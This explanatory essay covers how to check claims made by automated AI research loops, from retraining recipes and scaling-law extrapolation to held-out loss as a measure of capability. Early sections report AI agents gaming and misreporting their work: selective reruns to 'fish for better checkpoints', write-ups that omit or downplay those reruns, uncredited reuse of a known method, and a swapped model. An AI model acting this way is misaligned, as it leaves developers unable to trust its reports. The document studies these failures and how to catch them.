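An agent can also inflate a score by choosing which run to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

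On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times, and counted only the part of Sol's method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The agents' own accounts were more flattering. After making little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If run-to-run variation is normally distributed, the best of five runs will score, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model during training. It mentioned the reruns only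 in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or drew heavily on earlier work.

Training Fable 5's model again would, on average, remove the benefit of the luck, but it would not expose every misleading account. Epoch later tested GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in its training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, and did not mention the source. The improvement was real and would presumably survive retraining, but so would the false impression that Astra had invented something. That might not matter to a company that only wanted a better model, but a company deciding whether to hand its research over to agents would need to know where the method came from.

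Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, also reports that agents working offline on a contest to speed up training produced no fundamentally new method in any run. Some models were still much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

Some research has no score for an agent to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to Anthropic's models, and further credit for GPUs. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

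The reviewers objected to poorly justified data and experiments, weak conclusions and impenetrable writing. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. But the agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems. In about fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's self-review never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

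Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents supplied code to reproduce their results and gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. For example, in the study of the personas that language models adopt, a comparison with a rival method given the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim. So the papers' results could be honest and reproducible even when the papers failed to answer their research questions.

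The agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, a fault that would be especially hard to detect from a trained model's performance. In the second project, on detecting when a model's input data has changed, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". A later test may reveal that a loop kept a useless change, but if the loop wrongly discards a good one, nobody trains the better model and there is nothing to test. The 592 trials in Ning and colleagues' loop that ran properly but showed no gain may include some improvements that noise concealed.

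Companies' announcements need checking too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* presents the post-training as Sol's own work, whereas Kirgis and colleagues say OpenAI advertised Sol as having helped, saving its researchers several weeks. They also found no mention of Sol's contribution in OpenAI's 81-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Outsiders would need the training recipe to know how much of the work Sol did and whether it helped.

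### Training the model again

A written report is the easiest to inflate, because an agent only has to leave out the failed runs. Inflating a score takes more effort, but an agent that controls the data, the training and the choice of run has several ways to do it. The agent has the least influence over the result when someone else trains a model from the agent's recipe and tests it on new questions.

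To make that check, a developer should ask for the training recipe (the code, data, settings and name of the starting model) as well as the finished weights. PostTrainBench scored the weights that agents submitted, so the organisers had to read Kimi K2.5's code to discover that it had swapped the model. A developer who uses the submitted code to train a fresh copy of the right base model doesn't need to spot the swap, because a bad recipe will produce a bad model.

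The developer also has to inspect the data before training, since retraining would repeat any leak. A search for the exact wording of test questions would have caught MiniMax M2.5, but it can miss paraphrases and datasets that other people built from a benchmark. PostTrainBench instructs its auditing agent to treat data as forbidden when the agent cannot tell whether it overlaps with the test, which will sometimes penalise honest work. When the doubtful data is only a small part of the recipe, the developer can train one model with it and one without it to see how much of the gain depends on it.

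One new run of each model may not be enough, because luck affects the developer's runs too. The developer should train several models with the change and several without it, give both groups the same training time, and compare the averages. Deciding the number of runs in advance and counting all of them prevents the kind of selection that made Fable 5's method look better than it was. Training time should be equal because a slower method can look better just by using more compute, as Sol's did.

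Finally, the developer needs a test that the agent has never had access to. Agents in PostTrainBench could score their models on the target benchmark during the ten hours, so even an agent that never trained on the questions could keep whichever version of its model happened to do best on them, as Hu and Tang's loops did. A new test should also break any connection between the training data and the old test that a model could have used, as the new households did in BaitBench. Public benchmarks are a poor source of questions for this test because they may already be in the model's pretraining data.

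Retraining a small model with and without a change costs little. At the prices Rank and colleagues give, three ten-hour runs of each would cost at most $180 in GPU time. The developer only has to do this for the ideas it wants to use, even if the loop tried hundreds. Skilled people's time is the larger expense, and Owen and Bye argue that having to check all of an agent's research carefully undercuts the value of using one. Repeating the pretraining of a company's largest model even once would take weeks or months, so developers confirm changes to it on small models. A real gain on a small model can still shrink as the model grows.

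## Checking that a gain from small runs holds at full scale

Developers try out changes on small models because the compute needed for training rises roughly with the square of a model's size. A model with ten times as many parameters also needs about ten times as much text, so training it takes about a hundred times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Automated research loops need many runs. In the speed contest, Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs and lowered the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

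Karpathy expects the large AI companies to set many agents to work on small models and then to "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales" (quoted in Kahn, *The Karpathy Loop*, 2026). This works only if a gain on a small model predicts a gain on a large one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone cannot establish this, so checking it requires training larger models.

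### Extrapolating from small runs

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The usual form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. To use the formula, a developer trains models of several small sizes with the same recipe, finds the values of $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit the measured losses, and then enters the size of the planned full run. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so if $D$ is always 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice, the formula also gives loss as a function of compute.

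Two recipes can have curves that cross. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, fitted the formula to two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW is the long-standing default, and Muon is a newer rival:

$$L_{\text{AdamW}} = 1.7324 + \frac{21.4289}{N^{0.1555}} + \frac{276.4235}{D^{0.2804}}$$

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 1.8063 + \frac{32.7458}{N^{0.1864}} + \frac{59.0221}{D^{0.2074}}$$

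For a model with 130 million parameters and 2.6 billion tokens, the AdamW formula gives 1.732 + 1.173 + 0.633, or about 3.539. The table shows the same calculation at four sizes, each with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Compute, relative to the smallest | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1 | 3.539 | 3.471 | 0.068 |
| 1.2 billion | 85 | 2.902 | 2.886 | 0.016 |
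| 7 billion | 2,900 | 2.571 | 2.573 | −0.002 |
| 70 billion | 290,000 | 2.282 | 2.297 | −0.014 |

A loop that compared the two optimizers at 130 million parameters would choose Muon by a wide margin. If the curves are right, that choice would make a 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse and a 70-billion-parameter model clearly worse.

The curves may well be wrong at those sizes, because Wen and colleagues trained nothing larger than 1.2 billion parameters. Their formulas typically miss the measured losses by 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, which is already more than the predicted gap at 7 billion. At larger sizes the gap depends increasingly on the two values of $E$, which differ by 0.074. Lourie and colleagues tested how well small runs determine $E$ by fitting the same law to separate samples of runs. The fitted curves agreed near the sizes they had trained, but the estimates of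 $E$ varied widely. Someone who picks the recipe with the lowest predicted loss at a size far larger than those trained is therefore mostly picking the lowest estimate of $E$, which may be lowest by luck.

### When the settings are at fault

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in compute. By that rule, Muon's lead in the table corresponds to a change in compute of about 38 percent at 130 million parameters and about 11 percent at 1.2 billion.

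Those figures are close to the speedups that Wen and colleagues measured. They compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned the hyperparameters for each. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Some earlier papers had reported optimizers that trained models at least twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make a 100-million-parameter model train about twice as fast, so many of the rivals had beaten a badly tuned baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best of them were 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the advantage no longer raised benchmark scores, with AdamW averaging 67.15 percent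 on ten tests and Muon 66.98 percent.

A research loop can easily make the same mistake, since it may spend hundreds of trials on tuning its new recipe and none on tuning the old one. If an agent adds a component and improves the learning rate in the same edit, the component gets credit for the gain from both changes.

Qiu and colleagues dispute the finding that the advantage shrinks. They argue that the best learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) change as a model gets wider, and differently for each optimizer. When they scaled both settings by rules worked out for each optimizer, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the settings constant, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

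Wen and colleagues varied their settings with model size, predicting the best ones for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models, but they confirmed the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues checked all their optimizers on larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, which never improved the result. Their evidence on Muon at around a billion parameters is therefore stronger than the other study's. Neither study tested models as large as those AI companies sell. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a variant of Muon, so the optimizer works at that size, but one model isn't enough to tell how AdamW would have done.

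A disappointing large run therefore has at least two possible explanations. The gain may have been false, or it may have been real but the developer carried over settings that suited only the small model. A developer who assumes the gain was false will sometimes throw away a good change.

### How small a model can be

Surveys have found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues tested whether the small size of the models was the cause. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions at 268 million. The result depended mainly on how many hyperparameter combinations they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they could see no law, and with 16 the results were too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 the predictions were accurate.

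Small models need this much tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should tune thoroughly at small sizes, where runs take little compute, and can then scale up with simple rules.

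That advice seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that slightly wrong settings erased a gain at 1.4 billion parameters, but comparing two good optimizers requires more precise settings than training a sound model does. If a token averages four or five characters, a difference of 0.1 bits per character changes the loss per token by about 0.3, roughly twenty times Muon's lead at 1.2 billion parameters in the table.

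Lourie and colleagues tried their method on an old question about the transformer, the design behind most language models. The question is whether its normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range, should go after each block of the network (post-norm) or before it (pre-norm). Researchers took almost three years to settle on pre-norm. The new experiment used hundreds of models at 4 and 34 million parameters, and 256 more at 134 million as a check. At the exchange rates above, it took about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model, and the check accounted for 4 of those.

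Which design came out ahead in the fitted curves depended on how irreducible loss was treated. Post-norm overtook pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one value. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they had trained and was easier to tune. That choice is sensible, although they already knew which design the field had settled on. An automated research loop that always kept the recipe with the lowest extrapolated loss could have chosen post-norm.

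The method covers changes to the model with the training data held fixed. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined changes to the data by comparing 23 ways of selecting and mixing text. Researchers usually train a small model on each candidate dataset with identical settings, but the ranking can depend on those settings. For two versions of one dataset, a slight increase in the learning rate put the version with more duplicates removed ahead of the other. Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models with a learning rate at least thirty times lower than normal. The ranking from models with 125 million parameters then almost matched the ranking from separately tuned models with a billion, with a rank correlation above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical order. An automated research loop would need explicit instructions to do this,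 because such a low rate makes the small models worse.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Developers also want to forecast scores on particular tasks, which follow less regular patterns than loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion. The ladder used about 1 percent of the compute used for the two large models. The researchers first predicted each large model's loss on the correct answers from its size and amount of training data, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores for both models on four of the eight tasks. The average error over all eight tasks was 4 points, so the other four must have averaged at least 6.

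Later evidence suggests that many tasks are unpredictable in this way. Lourie and colleagues cite 2025 work, also co-authored by Lourie, which found that as few as 39 percent of downstream tasks (those used to test a model after pretraining) scale reliably. As models grow, performance jumps suddenly on some tasks and gets worse on others, at least for a while.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, blame part of the trouble on the two steps, since errors in the first carry into the second. They predict accuracy directly from compute:

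$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. On twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 points, though it was 5.6 on school arithmetic problems. The direct method also did better than the two-step method on the same models. However, these forecasts extended to only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting. Bhagia and colleagues' larger target used about 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run, and the smaller average error is weak evidence of which method would do better over that range.

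Both kinds of forecast help a company decide whether a planned model is worth training. They are less useful for choosing between two similar recipes, because an error of 2 points could hide a real difference of half a point.

### Autoresearch on a larger model

Karpathy's agent searched for improvements on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer one. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, his project for training small language models, records how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that outperforms OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The model must score above 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations. The agent's changes cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, the 11 percent improvement Karpathy reported.

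Repeated runs make that result more convincing. Seven identical runs of the previous recipe averaged 0.2571, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of them missed the target, so a single run could have made the recipe look like a success or a failure. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690, even though they trained on less text. If the new runs vary as much as the old ones, the difference between the averages is about four times its standard error, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Loss improved much less, from 0.71854 to 0.71808 bits per byte, and Karpathy stopped shortening the training at that point to avoid making loss worse.

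The leaderboard reports only the combined effect of the changes, so some of the 20 may do nothing in the larger model. Settings in nanochat do not always carry over to larger models. People had tuned its batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, to about half a million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model worked better with a million. Karpathy later wrote on Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch had cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another training project, and it tried several changes to the architecture, "some of which actually helped".

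Two more projects found that gains survived outside the original search. *AutoData* (2026) had agents write rules for selecting training text and test them on a small GPT-2 model. The best rules beat selection methods designed by people and carried over to several model sizes. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten-minute runs to find ways to reduce resource use, such as cutting parameters or memory. A further search combined and adapted these ideas, and the resulting model trained for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original program. The experiment tested longer training, but the two models were about the same size, so it doesn't show whether the gain would hold in a larger one. The searches also used only one random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as a model's starting weights.

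The direct evidence on automated research loops is encouraging, but it comes from models that are tiny by commercial standards and from projects that had a success to report.

### A forecast before the full run

A developer should at least train both the old recipe and the new one at several well-separated sizes. If the new recipe's lead shrinks as the models get larger, the gain may not hold at full scale, and tests at a single size can't reveal this. Both recipes should get the same number of tuning runs at each size. Otherwise the new recipe may win only because the automated research loop has already tuned it.

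Both recipes also need repeated runs with different seeds. OpenAI requires this in Parameter Golf, where a new record must normally lower the loss by at least 0.005, with enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01, meaning that luck alone would produce such a result less than one time in a hundred. The number of runs needed depends on the noise. CORE scores in nanochat have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so a developer would need about nine runs of each recipe for a difference of 0.005 to be twice its standard error. This is feasible for nanochat, where a run takes two hours, but a company could not train its largest model that many times.

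Before the full run starts, the developer should write down the loss it expects the old and new recipes to reach at full size, with a margin of error. A company has little reason to retrain its old recipe at that size just for comparison, so the forecast has to take the place of that run. Without a forecast, almost any improvement over the last model will look like a success for the new recipe, because the new model will usually also be larger and trained on more data.

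Even a good forecast can miss false gains, such as the five useless changes among 20 in the earlier example. If each change should save 0.5 percent of the compute, the company expects to save 10 percent but saves only 7.5. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, the missing 2.5 percent would raise the loss by about 0.125 percent, or 0.003 on a loss of 2.5. Wen and colleagues' formulas were off by at least that much, even at the sizes they had trained. If all 20 changes did nothing, the loss would be about 0.0125 higher than forecast, which a careful developer might notice.

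Full runs are also too infrequent to guide the search, so most of the correction has to come from models of intermediate size. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes about 1 percent as much compute to train, so a developer can train it several times, leaving out a different group of changes each time to see which still help.

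## Checking that lower loss means a more capable model

If a full run reaches the loss its developer forecast, the changes found in small runs still help at full size, at least with predicting text. But customers want a model that can do their work, so the developer also needs to know whether the model with lower loss will be better after post-training. Held-out loss is probably the hardest to game of all the scores a loop can optimise, because of how it scores a prediction.

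### Why prediction is hard to fake

Suppose hospital records continue the phrase "the patient was" with "discharged" 70 percent of the time and "readmitted" 30 percent of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. An overconfident model that assigns 90 percent to "discharged" and 10 percent to "readmitted" has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is very large whenever the word is "readmitted". Both models would score 70 percent on a test that only counted how often the word with the highest probability was correct.

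The same holds for any text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\ln q(x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is how often each continuation occurs and $q$ is the probability the model gives it. $H(p)$ is the surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor, 0.61 in the example. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by the model's errors. It is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. Overconfidence therefore raises the expected loss on text new to the model.

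New test text is also easy to obtain. Experts have to write a benchmark's questions and check its answers, but any document the model has not seen can test prediction. To compare 19 models, Ivanov collected nine datasets containing only text written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. OpenAI scores its models on code from its own codebase. A developer can keep several such collections unused and switch to a new one whenever the research loop may have adapted to the previous one.

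Loss is also precise, because every token in the test contributes to it. If the difference between two models' per-token losses had a standard deviation of 0.3, and tokens were independent, the average difference over a million tokens would have a standard error of 0.0003. The real error is larger because tokens in the same document are correlated. By comparison, the score of a model that gets half the questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

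An agent can still game the loss if the scoring program doesn't check that the model's probabilities add up to one, as the formula requires. It could give every token a probability of 0.9 and report a loss of 0.11. The loss can also be misleadingly low if the training data contains near-copies of the test text. This is a particular danger with code, because programmers reuse the same passages in many files. A test file can be absent from the training data while most of its contents are there under another name. A developer can prevent the first problem with a few lines of code and reduce the second by testing on text written after the training data was collected.

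The harder problem is that loss, even when measured honestly, weights every token equally. Predicting text well draws on grammar, facts, arithmetic and program logic, so almost anything a model learns can lower its loss, but the size of the drop has little to do with how much people value what it learned. In a 1,000-token proof, for example, a single token might settle whether the argument works. Raising the model's probability for that token from 10 to 90 percent lowers its average loss on the proof by ln(9)/1000, or about 0.0022. Making every token 1 percent more probable, say 0.505 instead of 0.5, lowers it by about 0.01. The second improvement lowers the loss more than four times as much, although a mathematician would much prefer the first.

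### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, Pachocki released loss figures for 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, the most detailed public record of loss at a leading company. The models were all scored on the same unseen code. Pachocki wants developers to use this measure to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards. He released the figures even though they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

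GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. GPT-3.5's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, which means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The model at 0.76 had a perplexity of 2.1.

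Raschka points out that the chart measures prediction rather than task success, but finds it fascinating how well the figures still correlate with how good the models seem in practice. The correlation is only suggestive, because the newer models also had more and better post-training, and it is not very specific. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

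Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year. The ratio also depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR puts it at roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

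A sudden change like this could mean that research had sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary improvements together, then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks other explanations should be preferred only if they are more convincing.

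If gw is right, the episode counts in favour of loss as a research measure. OpenAI's products improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, so anyone who judged its research by benchmarks or sales would have seen no problem, even though the loss record shows that pretraining had nearly stalled. Revenue, Dai's outermost loop, would not have revealed the fault because progress elsewhere made up for it.

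But the flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.938 instead of 0.91. That increase is larger than the yearly fall in loss of 0.022, so it could hide a year of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

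Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's explanation, since a problem with one company's pretraining would not show up in another's curve. Each company measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

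### Using loss to guide research and to limit it

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" because researchers can use it, for example, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections concern a separate proposal in Pachocki's post that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

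*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a summary in Japanese, sets out three drawbacks Kaplan sees in basing such limits on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses the reply to raise a further worry, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Anthropic says it will follow several measures instead of loss, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

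A company using a research loop wants the lowest loss it can get, and it hurts itself if the number is false. A company under a limit would instead want to report a high loss for a strong model. This is far easier, because anyone can make a model predict worse on purpose, but lowering its loss on unseen text takes better predictions. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the test contains a Z. The model could still be arbitrarily capable. So the ease of dodging a limit is not evidence that a loop could deceive its own developer.

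Because loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, an automated research loop that improves post-training needs another score. A loop that improves pretraining can still use loss, provided that a better base model also leads to a better model after post-training.

### Models trained on the same data

That condition holds best when the training data stays the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared how well models predicted ordinary text with how well they predicted the correct answers in benchmarks. Models pretrained on the same data fell on nearly the same line relating the two, even when they differed in size, optimizer settings, or architecture. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Changing the pretraining data moved models onto another line.

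This means that if an automated research loop keeps the data fixed, how a model reached its loss hardly matters. If one agent lowers the loss by redesigning the network and another lowers it by the same amount with a better learning rate, both models should do about equally well on the benchmark answers. Autoresearch is therefore well placed to rely on loss, because its agent edits a training script and doesn't change the data.

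Other experiments gave similar results. Researchers followed models of many sizes through training and found that perplexity predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. It also predicted a model's behaviour better than size or training compute did. A small model trained long enough to match a larger one's perplexity did about as well on the tasks.

A stronger test is to choose recipes by loss alone and look at benchmarks only afterwards. Researchers at Stanford University did this while studying how to train when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. A model trained on the same text too many times, or with too many parameters for the amount of text, starts to memorise and its held-out loss rises. They prevented this by tuning regularization, which includes weight decay, separately for each model size. They lowered the loss further by training several models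 and averaging their predictions. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss their method could reach, even with unlimited compute.

The researchers used the benchmarks only after choosing the recipes, and the recipes with lower loss also scored better. Because the benchmarks were not used to choose the recipes, the winner's curse could not inflate those scores, so their agreement with loss is evidence that loss was a good target.

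Agreement between loss and benchmark scores is easiest to see when the differences in loss are large. Muon's slight lead over AdamW in loss at 1.2 billion parameters did not show up on benchmarks, but ten benchmarks may be too noisy to reveal the effect of so small a lead. Karpathy's nanochat results are harder to reconcile with the rule that lower loss means a more capable model, because the agent's changes clearly raised benchmark scores while loss barely moved. A loop that selected changes by final loss alone would have kept almost none of them.

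### When the lowest loss is not the best start

The more serious problem is that a base model may predict well but respond poorly to further training. Researchers found a case of this when they varied only the weight decay in pretraining. Three of the settings gave losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064, and the setting with the lowest loss did not produce the best model after fine-tuning (further training on examples of particular tasks).

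An automated loop could not have detected the error from the loss measurements. The gap between the two lowest losses is 0.012, more than twice the margin that OpenAI requires for a record in Parameter Golf. Repeated runs would probably confirm the gap, and new held-out text would confirm it too. The choice is wrong because the loss measures the model at the end of pretraining, whereas the developer wants to know how capable the model can become with further training.

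One possible explanation is that stronger weight decay leaves a model easier to change later. If so, an automated research loop could make the problem worse over time, because each edit that lowers the loss looks like progress even if it makes the model slightly harder to change.

For small models, a simple remedy is for the developer to take the few recipes with the lowest losses, give each the same short post-training, and compare the finished models. Doing this every few dozen accepted changes would show whether the loop had begun to lower loss at the expense of the finished model's capability, while there were still few changes to search for the cause. Loss is therefore more useful for choosing which recipes to compare than for picking the best of them when their losses are close.

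### What loss leaves out

With weight decay, loss ranked base models wrongly. OpenAI's reasoning models differ in that the finished models improved enormously while the loss hardly changed. Kaplan's reply includes the clearest figures, which oaoage gives as follows. The score is AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
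| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

Lorica also cites o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, which GPT-4o does not do. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points less than o3.

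GPT-4.5 still beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and neither was trained as a reasoning model. So when post-training was similar, the model with the lower loss scored higher. Two models are not much evidence, but this comparison is more relevant to a pretraining loop than the one between GPT-4.5 and o3.

Ivanov tried to separate the two influences in models whose weights are public. He fitted an equation of the form

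$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted so that tokenizers make no difference, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The constant $c$ is then the yearly gain among models with equal loss. The 19 reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. The equation explained 90 percent of the variation in their scores, and it put $c$ at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, and dividing one figure by the other gives 52 percent.

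Ivanov takes this to mean that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. He cautions that it may not, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the methods still open to them. The result is less useful for judging a loop. The models range from 8 billion parameters to a trillion, so a large part of the fit must come from big models beating small ones at both prediction and tasks. A developer can't use the fit to tell whether a 0.01 difference in loss between two similar recipes reflects a difference in capability.

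The date in the equation also stands for everything that changed over those 18 months, which includes better post-training but also longer reasoning, pretraining data better suited to the benchmarks, and leaked test questions. Some of the 6.9 points could therefore come from gaming the index, in which case part of the gap between loss and capability would come from a fault in the capability score.

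Limited evidence suggests that the index's recent growth is uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning raises ability more in the situations developers train for than in others, while a lower loss may reflect a broader improvement.

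### Two trends that broke at different times

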